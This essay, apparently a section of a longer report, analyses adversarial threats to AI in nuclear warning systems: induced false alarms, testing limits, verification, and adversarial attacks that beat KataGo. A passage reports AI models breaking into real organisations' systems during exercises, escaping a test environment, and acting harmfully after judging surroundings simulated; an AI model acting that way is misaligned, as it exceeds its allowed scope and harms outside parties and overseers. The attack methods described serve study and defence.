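Engineers estimate the risk from accidents by multiplying the loss from each failure mode by its probability and adding up the results, which gives an average loss. The danger from an opponent is closer to the largest single loss among the failures that the opponent can find and has the means to cause. Removing a failure that might have happened by chance therefore lowers the accident risk, but it lowers the danger from an opponent only if the opponent would have chosen that failure.

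Suppose a warning system has ten flaws, all equally harmful and equally likely to cause a failure by chance. Engineers fix nine of them, and accidental failures fall by 90%. But an opponent who can find the tenth flaw can do as much harm as before. The more places the opponent can check, the less the repairs help. An opponent who can check only one of the ten places where the flaws were, picked at random, finds the remaining flaw one time in ten, so the repairs work as well as they do against chance. One who can check five places finds it half the time, and one who can check all ten always finds it.

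An opponent can also choose when to attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that the success rate of attacks depends partly on how long attackers are willing to wait for good conditions. Suppose two radars watch the same area, and each is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the other. By chance, both would be out at the same time for less than an hour a year. An opponent who can jam either radar, and knows when the other is down for maintenance, has about a week a year in which to blind both.

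### A false alarm that someone causes

Someone can raise a warning system's false-alarm rate on purpose. Suppose a hypothetical system is used in a crisis where the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1%. The system would detect a real attack 99% of the time, and in simulated crises it raised a false alarm once in 100,000 trials.

In a million such crises, there would be 10,000 attacks, and the system would correctly report 9,900 of them. In the other 990,000 crises, it would raise about 10 false alarms. An officer who trusted an alarm would therefore be right 99.9% of the time.

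Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that an opponent or a third party induces a false alarm during a crisis without an attack. The system raises about 49,500 more false alarms in the million crises, against the same 9,900 true ones, and the chance that an alarm is genuine falls to about 17%. Much smaller chances of interference also matter:

| Chance that someone induces a false alarm | False alarms in a million crises | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
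|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 17% |

Peacetime testing would give the same result, one false alarm in 100,000 trials, in every row of this table. Someone who knew how to fool the system would save the method for a crisis, because using it earlier would give engineers a chance to find and fix the weakness. More trials of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the accidental rate but no information about the induced rate. To tell which row applied, the officers would need to know who might want to deceive them and what those people had learned about the system.

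According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), analysts who update a probability on new information have to allow for missed warnings as well as false alarms. An opponent about to attack would want the system to give no warning. With the figures above, the chance of an attack when there is no warning is normally about one in 10,000. If the attacker can suppress the warning half the time, that chance rises to about one in 200.

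A leader who knew that an alarm might be a deception could still have reason to strike first. In the earlier example of two rivals with 100 missiles each, a leader whose missiles were easy to destroy did better by striking first once the chance of an attack rose above 10%. If the alarm concerned preparations for an attack, rather than missiles already in flight, a leader who correctly lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 99.9% to 17% to allow for deception would still be above that threshold.

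### A race to find the flaws

Defenders may not find weaknesses before an attacker does, even though they usually have more people and money than any one attacker. *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, explains why with an imagined case. A member of the Irish Republican Army called Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers. An army specialist called Brian has to find the software's flaws before Paddy does.

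The software, which resembles Windows 2000, has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Someone who searches for t hours finds any particular flaw with probability 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is a billion hours. Paddy has a day job and can search for only 1,000 hours a year, so he can expect to find one flaw. Brian has the source code, dozens of specialists and the help of allied governments, so he has 10 million hours. He finds about 10,000 flaws, but there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's is among them.

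In Anderson's paper, Brian, the defender, finds 100,000 flaws and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. Both figures are ten times too high for the paper's own inputs, and Brian would need 100 million hours of testing to reach them. The error overstates the defender's chances, so correcting it strengthens the argument. A defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources has a 99% chance of not knowing about the flaw the attacker has found.

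More searching by both sides makes matters worse at first but eventually reverses this result. Suppose the attacker and the defender both increase their searching by the same factor, as they might if both acquired software that looks for flaws automatically. Suppose also that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker strikes.

| Effort on both sides | Flaws the defender finds and fixes | Unfixed flaws the attacker can expect to hold | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
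|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 times | About 95,000 | 9 | Over 99% |
| 100 times | About 632,000 | 37 | Over 99% |
| 1,000 times | All but about 45 | 0.05 | 4% |

At first, the number of usable flaws the attacker finds grows almost in proportion to the search effort, because the defender has found only a small share of the flaws. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker keeps finding flaws that no longer work. A military that adopted automated searching could therefore be less safe for some years even if its opponents gained no relative advantage. Nobody can tell from the model how far along this process a real system is, because nobody knows how many flaws the system has.

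Anderson considers several things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the flaws affect security, in which case Paddy needs the equivalent of 100 volunteers, still far less effort than an adequate defence would take. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole family of flaws. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find everything wrong with it. Anderson doubts that software companies would do this, because it makes work harder for the developers they need to attract. That obstacle matters less to an air force commissioning its own launch equipment than to a company selling an operating system.

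The results also depend on every flaw being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the software has only 1,000 flaws and that each takes an average of a million hours to find. Paddy can still expect to find one in his 1,000 hours. But in 10 million hours, Brian now has a more than 99.99% chance of finding any given flaw, so he almost certainly knows about Paddy's. The defender's problem comes from flaws that are numerous and individually rare. Where attackers mostly use flaws that are easy to find, a large testing effort helps the defender quickly.

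The model also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides used the same AI model to look for weaknesses, they would tend to find the same ones, and the defender's chance of having found the same flaw as the attacker would be well above 1%. This overlap would help a defender who made repairs promptly. In Anderson's story, however, Brian sends Microsoft so many reports that the company stops reading them. Anderson also gives a reason not to report a flaw at all. An intelligence agency that finds one in widely used software can protect its own citizens by revealing it or spy on foreigners by keeping quiet, and its officials get more credit for successful spying.

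### Repairs to systems that learn

A programmer can correct errors in conventional software because they are in particular lines of code, but a model trained on examples has no such list of errors to fix. If a classifier mistakes a certain pattern of heat for a missile, slightly different patterns will probably fool it too. There may be too many of these to count, in which case assuming that the flaws are finite means little in practice.

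Repairs are also less dependable. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, warns in a policy brief that existing methods of making AI more robust tend to involve trade-offs and may solve one problem while making another worse. For example, retraining the classifier to ignore a deceptive heat pattern might make it slower to recognise a real missile with a similar pattern.

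Even a modest rate of faulty repairs raises the attacker's chance of success in the search race. In the last row of the table, the attacker had a 4% chance of holding an unfixed flaw. If one repair in ten creates a new flaw as hard to find as the old one, and the attacker spends the same million hours searching the repaired system, that chance rises to about 12%. If every second repair creates a new flaw, it rises above 99%, even though the defender has spent 10 billion hours searching.

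Some specialists think that part of the problem cannot be repaired. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on workshops held in 2017 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. One group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce realistic fakes, concluded that most machine-learning methods are intrinsically vulnerable to manipulation. If so, the model's result that enough searching defeats the attacker would not hold for these systems. However, one workshop group's opinion is weak evidence about models built nine years later, and attacks on current models are a better test.

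### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about how opponents differ from chance well before militaries had capable AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government borrowed methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents to decide which of many possible targets to protect.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites. If failures happen by chance, the best policy is to concentrate the money where it achieves the most, but if an opponent chooses them, it is better to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to the risk.

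In an invented example, two command centres would each suffer 100 units of damage from a failure. The military has 9 units of money to spend, and each unit removes 10 units of damage at the modern centre or 5 at the old one. If accidents are equally likely at both, the best plan is to spend everything on the modern centre, which cuts the damage there to 10 and the average to 55. But an opponent would attack the old centre and cause the full 100. Spending 6 units on the old centre and 3 on the modern one limits the damage to 70 at either, the best possible result against an opponent, but raises the average loss from accidents to 70. An equal split falls between these two plans on both measures, with an average of about 66 and a worst case of about 78. More protection against an opponent can therefore mean less protection against accidents, and a military has to decide how much of one to give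 up for the other.

The sharpest disagreement was over a bioterrorism assessment that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a given target, select a given agent, obtain it and so on, and a computer model combined these estimates with the likely casualties. In a 2008 review, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions like random events. The probability that an adversary will choose a course of action, the committee wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input." It said analysts should start from what the terrorists want and can do, assume they can observe the defences, and work out what they would choose. The committee also reported mathematical errors and advised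 the government not to use the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

In a separate commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagine experts using the same method before September 2001. The experts would have assigned a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon. If each had been 1%, an attack that killed 3,000 people would have contributed an expected 0.3 deaths, and the risk would have looked insignificant. The example is somewhat unfair, because an analyst is supposed to add up all the possible attacks, and many small numbers can make a large one. But the total would still have given little sign that attackers had settled on this plan, or that locking cockpit doors was urgent.

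In its response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken the terrorists' aims and cunning into account, and that outside experts considered the method reasonable or at worst debatable. It said that some of the committee's proposed models were themselves unrealistic, because they assumed that terrorists would know which attack would cause the most damage and choose it. A biological attack involves many complicated steps, and even the US government, after a decade of work on computer models, could not always predict the results. A better model would use the consequences that terrorists expect, but DHS noted that nobody had the data for it. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. That agreement shows that the rankings did not depend much on the method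 of calculation, but it does not show that terrorists would follow them.

### When the estimate itself misleads

Gerald Brown, one of the committee's members, and the risk analyst Tony Cox then tried to show that even well-informed experts could give harmful advice. In one of their examples, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which seem too likely to fail. He carries out the middle one, so his use of the ranking makes it wrong. An attacker who trusted the defender's judgement of what would work would instead choose the top attack, and then even a random ranking would appear accurate.

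Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, B is the attacker's obvious choice. Concentrating the defence on B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while splitting it saves 480,000.

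Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. Concentrating the defence on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting it now saves 576,000. The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% were correct throughout, but the best decision changed because of what the attacker would know later. A defender who asked only which attack was more likely to succeed would have overlooked this.

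Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders. Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The attackers know that their elite members carried out most of the A attacks and their ordinary members nearly all of the B attacks. Within each group, B had worked about twice as often as A. Both groups respond to the new defences by shifting towards B, and the success rate within each roughly doubles. The example assumes that elite attackers had mostly used the method that worked less well for them, which is odd for clever opponents. Still, a military could make the same mistake with a record of intrusions into its networks, because the methods that succeeded most often might be those that the best intruders happened to favour.

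In Brown and Cox's example, better information for the attacker leads to fewer attacks but more harm, although they also claim that it can reduce the danger. If the attacker can test both A and B beforehand, there is a 28% chance that neither would work, in which case the attacker does not attack. These abandoned attacks would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60%, when the attacker can test neither plan, to 72%.

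The risk analysts Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins objected that toy examples prove little about real risk assessments and that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. The point about counterexamples is logically correct, but it shows only that the method can fail, not how often it does in practice.

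An evaluation of a Pentagon programme for forecasting political crises found that simple models could come close to its target of 80% accuracy mainly by predicting that current conditions would continue. A model that always predicts this misses every new outbreak of conflict. Accuracy would be just as misleading for a nuclear warning tool, since one that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since 1945.

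The argument has since become less polarised. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), an earlier volume of the study for Congress, lists probabilistic assessment alongside game theory and other methods, and concludes that different methods suit different problems. Its committee doubted that an overall estimate of the risk of nuclear war would help policymakers much, but saw value in narrower questions, such as how reliably a particular detector works.

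The same division makes sense for AI in nuclear warning. Engineers can and should measure how often a sensor fails by accident. But the 5% chance of an induced alarm is a judgement about people that testing cannot supply. Brown and Cox recommend using a range of probabilities that fit what the defender knows, and choosing the policy whose worst result across that range is least bad. For the alarm in the earlier table, the range could run from 17% to 99.9%, so a policy of launching on that alarm alone would be hard to defend.

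### What limits a real opponent

DHS's complaint about assuming that terrorists are all-knowing applies to states too, though less strongly. A state can employ thousands of specialists and may steal designs or buy similar equipment to practise on. But it cannot easily rehearse against another country's live warning system, because a failed attempt could expose the method. Secrecy about the system prevents outsiders from judging its safety, but it also leaves an attacker unsure whether a trick will work.

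Money and time also limit an opponent's choice. An opponent may know of a serious weakness that would take years and a well-placed agent to exploit, and may settle for an easier one that does less damage. The failure engineers are likely to face is therefore often less severe than the worst one they can imagine.

Motive matters most in the nuclear case. For terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, the defender's worst outcome is the best one. A nuclear rival, by contrast, may be the most able to cause a false alarm but the least willing. If Russia convinced American officers that Russian missiles were on the way, Russia would be the likely victim of the response.

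Third parties may want to induce a false alarm but have little ability to do so. Suppose a rival would succeed half the time if it tried, but there is only one chance in 1,000 that it would try. A terrorist group or a small state would succeed only one time in 50, but there is an even chance that it would try. The rival adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of an induced alarm, and the weaker party adds 1 point. Together they reduce the chance that the invented system's alarm is genuine from near certainty to about even. Defence planners who rank opponents by capability would focus on the rival, even though the weaker party poses the greater risk.

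A rival's restraint also has exceptions. It would not apply to a state that had already decided to attack and wanted to blind the other side's sensors. A state might provoke minor false alarms in calm periods, when nobody was likely to launch, so that officers learned to ignore the system. A rival could even cause an alarm without meaning to. An intruder who altered a model's data to hide a few conventional aircraft, for instance, could not be sure what other errors the change would cause. CSET warns that interfering with an adversary's AI could set off unforeseen failures and lead to accidental escalation, and recommends that governments hold back from such operations where that risk is significant.

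## Why can planners not list and test every scenario?

To check whether a warning or planning system is safe, a military usually lists the situations the system might face, tests it in each, and fixes whatever fails. No one can do this completely, for five reasons: there are too many combinations of circumstances, the worst failures are rare, planners can't imagine every situation, the rival's systems are secret, and the rival is free to respond. More computing power helps a great deal with the first problem, somewhat with the second, and very little with the other three.

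### The number of combinations

Suppose a warning system's behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a certain radar is working and whether the rival has announced a missile test. These conditions can combine in 2^20 ways, or about a million, and a computer running one test a second would test them all in 12 days. With 40 conditions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same computer would need about 35,000 years.

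Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of scenarios planners would have to test. The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. If each component could only be working or broken, the number of possible states would have at least 61 digits. The order of events can matter too, and 20 events can happen in more than two quintillion orders.

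Even so, this is the weakest of the five obstacles. A million computers could run the 1.1 trillion tests in about 13 days, and many of those tests would be unnecessary, because engineers can test two conditions separately if they affect separate parts of a program. In conventional software, engineers can read the code to see which conditions interact. They can skip fewer tests with a neural network, because nearly every input can influence the output.

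### Rare failures

Showing that a serious failure is rare is harder. If a system fails in any one trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts its analysis from the second formula. When p is small, the system has only about a 5% chance of passing 3/p trials without a failure. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

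| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute | Time at 1,000 trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years | 35 days |

Experience in real crises would tell planners little about how often a system fails. If it handled 20 crises without an error, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of crises.

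In the early 1990s, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, wrote about life-critical software and gave the arming of nuclear warheads as one example. They used a target like those aircraft have to meet, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

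Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment on six programs and calculated that finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures often, so the remaining faults are rarer and each repair improves reliability less. In the test record of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures less than quadrupled. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

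A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. On that basis, a warning system that had gone ten years without a false alarm would have an even chance of producing one in the next ten. The developer's past record helps only a little. If a contractor's last ten systems all met their reliability targets, similar reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too.

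These results are less discouraging for systems that people use rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and engineers could test an input in a tenth of a second, they could check it against the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. A tool that compares options in a crisis might be used almost that rarely, but a radar processor would not. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a leading international safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

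Running tests quickly does not make them realistic, however. The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of real use, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. An opponent can change the environment on purpose. Suppose one heat pattern fools a classifier and appears once in ten million simulated trials. Three million trials would probably miss it, and the engineers would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. If an opponent produced that pattern deliberately, the classifier would fail every time.

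### Failures that nobody imagines

Trials include only the conditions that a person thought of or a program generated. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, stated an "impossibility theorem" that no amount of analysis or imagination lets a person "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". The remark comes from "The Role of War Games and Exercises", his chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, and the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reproduces the passage. Schelling was arguing for war games, in which another player may do something the planner would never have thought of.

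The theorem concerns one person's list, and other people can add to it. They can also estimate how much is still missing. Suppose one team lists 60 ways a warning system could fail. A second team, working separately, lists 50, and 30 of them are also on the first list. The first team found 60% of what the second team found. If it also found 60% of all the failure modes, there are about 100. The two teams have listed 80 between them, which leaves about 20 that neither thought of.

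This estimate is least reliable when people have the same blind spots. Officers with similar training overlook similar things, so their lists overlap more. If the two lists had shared 45 items, the calculation would have suggested that only about two were missing, however many there really were. Planners can therefore be sure that they have missed something without knowing how much.

Sometimes the test itself is set up wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the exercises noticed for months. Anthropic checked its records only after a competitor, OpenAI,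 reported that some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but now judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

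These incidents show how an assumption can go untested because every test relies on it, although no opponent caused them and none involved a military system. They also cast doubt on how well exercises predict behaviour in a crisis. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what this implies for real situations. A planning tool that could tell an exercise from a war might also behave differently in each.

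### The rival's half of the system

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that as autonomous weapons become more complex, they can interact with each other and their surroundings in too many ways to verify. In a nuclear crisis, those surroundings include the rival's sensors, software and standing orders. These are secret, so neither side can test its system against the other's real one beforehand.

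A simple model shows how two programs can each work as designed and still be dangerous in combination. Two rivals, Blue and Red, each have software that recommends how far to raise the alert level of their forces. For every unit by which Red raises its alert, Blue's software recommends a rise of 1.1 units. Blue's planners assume that Red will raise its alert by 0.8 units for every unit Blue adds. In their tests, each exchange, meaning one response from each side, multiplies the original disturbance by 0.88, and after ten exchanges little more than a quarter of it remains. If Red instead matches Blue unit for unit, each exchange multiplies the disturbance by 1.1, and after ten exchanges it is 2.6 times its original size and still growing.

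Planners can test military AI systems against a range of assumed rivals, so the digital-rights group EFF overstates the problem when it calls the interactions between deployed systems "impossible to model". Blue can calculate that the exchange will die down only if Red adds less than about 0.91 units for each of Blue's. If Blue reduced its own response to 0.5 units for each of Red's, Red would have to add more than two units for each of Blue's before the alert escalated out of control. But a slower response leaves Blue's forces more exposed if Red really is preparing to attack. A real crisis also involves many systems at once, run by people who may ignore what the software recommends.

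Even one side's own systems are too large to test as a whole, which is why Shanahan calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient". Tests of single units can also miss a common-cause failure. Scharre warns that large numbers of autonomous weapons of the same type could fail at once. A commander who has planned for the loss of any one weapon could still be unprepared for this.

### Opponents who respond to the tests

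An opponent who learns which attacks a system has withstood knows to avoid them. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends subjecting AI systems for nuclear use, and the people who operate them, to "a range of known attacks". It also recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Both would be worth doing, since attackers often reuse methods that have worked. But a state planning a deception with so much at stake has good reason to develop a new method.

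Militaries can make the gaps in their testing harder for an opponent to find by keeping their test lists secret or drawing tests at random from a larger collection. However, an opponent can guess some of the tests from published research and may obtain the rest by spying.

Another way to cope with incomplete testing is to use a system only where it is known to work. Scharre argues that controlling an autonomous system includes being able to predict when it will fail and avoid those conditions. That may be enough in peacetime, but in war the enemy has an incentive to create those conditions. Scharre lists enemy manipulation among the possible causes of a mass failure.

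Test results also go out of date. If 5% of the test cases stop matching the rival's forces and tactics each month, nearly half will be obsolete after a year. Changes to a military's own software cause a similar problem. Since a repair can create new faults, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without failure. Strictly, a system that needed three million trials without a failure needs three million more after every update. Those trials would take less than an hour if software can replay 1,000 cases a second, but more than 8,000 years if each one is a day-long exercise with a full crew.

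This obstacle is the most serious of the five for deliberate attacks. More tests improve the defender's coverage, but the opponent still chooses how to attack after the tests are over.

### Listing outcomes instead of scenarios

Planners can avoid part of the problem by starting from the results they want to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works this way. Analysts name the unacceptable losses, such as a nuclear launch when no attack is under way, and draw a diagram of the people and machines that control each step. For every control action, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

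- Nobody takes the action when the situation requires it.
- Someone takes it when they should not.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

For an attack alarm, the second item covers the 1979 training tape, sunlight on clouds, a spoofed heat source and causes nobody has thought of. Analysts of a system with ten control actions have 40 entries to examine instead of a trillion or more scenarios. They can then write a rule that does not depend on the cause, for example that no alarm may reach the president as confirmed unless a different kind of sensor supports it.

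CSET similarly recommends that commanders define the properties each military AI system must have for its mission, including safeguards that detect when someone has compromised it. A National Academies study of dependable software also recommends that developers make explicit claims about the few properties that matter most and give more prominence to their assumptions about a system's surroundings.

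STPA covers only the links that someone has drawn in the diagram, so it will miss an analyst in another office who relies on a language model's summary if nobody has drawn that link. The rule about a separate sensor works only if no single cause can deceive both sensors, and in a real attack it could suppress a true alarm because the enemy had already destroyed one of them. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show how often either failure would happen. In its last stage, the people applying it must work out what could cause each unsafe action, which again depends on their imagination.

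### Grouping scenarios

Testers can make a long list manageable by grouping the cases that a system should treat alike and trying a few from each group. They can also design tests that each cover many combinations of conditions. With 40 yes-or-no conditions, nine well-chosen tests can include every possible combination of any two. There are 246 million possible combinations of any six, but about 1,200 random tests would miss only one of them on average. Many programming errors depend on just a few conditions, so these methods can find them effectively with few tests.

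Random testing offers much less protection against sabotage. Someone who poisons a model's data can choose a trigger that requires 20 particular conditions at once. Each random test would have about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting all of them, so 1,200 tests would have roughly a 0.1% chance of finding the trigger.

Grouping also assumes that a system will respond similarly to similar cases. Engineers can often rely on this with a bridge, since a bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that digital systems lack this continuity, because a small change in input can produce an entirely different result.

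### Proving what software will do

Formal verification replaces tests with mathematical proof. For example, a program with 40 yes-or-no inputs might pass on an alarm only if both a satellite and a radar report a launch. If either reports nothing, the program passes on no alarm, whatever the other 38 inputs are. This proves the result for three-quarters of the 1.1 trillion possible input combinations without running any of them.

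Engineers often try to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its answer. A very simple classifier might multiply each sensor reading by a weight, add up the products and report a missile if the total is above 1. Suppose a harmless scene scores 0.6, and the sizes of the weights, ignoring minus signs, add up to 10. If an opponent can change each reading by at most 0.02, the score can rise by at most 0.2, to 0.8. This proves that none of the infinitely many possible changes within that limit will cause a false alarm. But the guarantee only covers changes of up to 0.04 per reading, and at 0.05 the score could reach 1.1. A modern network has many layers, and calculating these limits through all of them takes far more computing and tends to guarantee a smaller range of changes.

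In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini worried that proofs could contain mistakes, and thought no practical problem was yet simple enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance. Both concerns have since eased. Computers can now check proofs, and in 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification.

A more basic limit is that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In Anthropic's exercises, a valid proof that the models could not harm outside systems could have prevented nothing if it wrongly assumed that the network had no internet connection. Some requirements are also hard to describe formally. Engineers can state precisely that an alarm needs two sensors, but they have no formula for whether a rival intends to attack or whether a summary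 has left out something important. CSET advises reserving questions about an adversary's intent for human judgement.

Small, simple programs are the easiest to prove correct, which is a problem for militaries. Littlewood and Strigini observe that protection against an enemy relies largely on sophisticated technology, while protection against a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. A full proof may be possible for a small program that checks whether two sensors agree, even when it is not possible for the AI that interprets their data.

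### What a passed test can certify

Scenario planning is a good way to find faults because a single failed test proves that one exists, but no number of passed tests can rule out others. If a fault appears in one trial in 1,000, then 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of revealing it. A war game might show that two headquarters read the same order differently, which would be worth correcting even if many other faults remained.

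Testing every scenario on a list cannot show that a system has no faults left. After three million clean trials, engineers could conclude that one version of the software, under the conditions they simulated, probably fails less than once in a million trials. They would have no basis for applying that figure to the next version, or to a crisis in which someone was trying to make the system fail.

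## What happens when people deliberately look for weaknesses in capable systems?

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the leading publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. The best of these won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

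Such a weakness should have been hard to find in Go, because KataGo trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Military warning and planning software has far more inputs for an opponent to tamper with.

### How weak players beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. To choose a move, it uses a neural network to identify promising moves and estimate who is winning, then examines possible future positions. The more positions it examines, the better it plays.

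Wang and colleagues had each attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but could not see the network's inner workings. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access. Each attacker trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

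A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without look-ahead. Training the attacker would take one graphics processor 20 days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

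The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it won in a completely different way. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate fell sharply near the end, often one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of KataGo's total. A laboratory with 100 processors could do that in a little over three weeks.

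The second attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead. It still won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the unrepaired version at that setting, the attacker won 97.3%. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

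The attacker was still not a good player. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

People could also copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that when the world's strongest professional played KataGo that year, he received a two-stone head start and extra time because humans can no longer compete with it on even terms.

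The attacking program did badly against Go programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another. People who understood its method did better, beating four programs besides KataGo. An opponent might therefore discover a weakness in a public system and exploit it in a secret one. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

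### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker won less and less often, and eventually lost all 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

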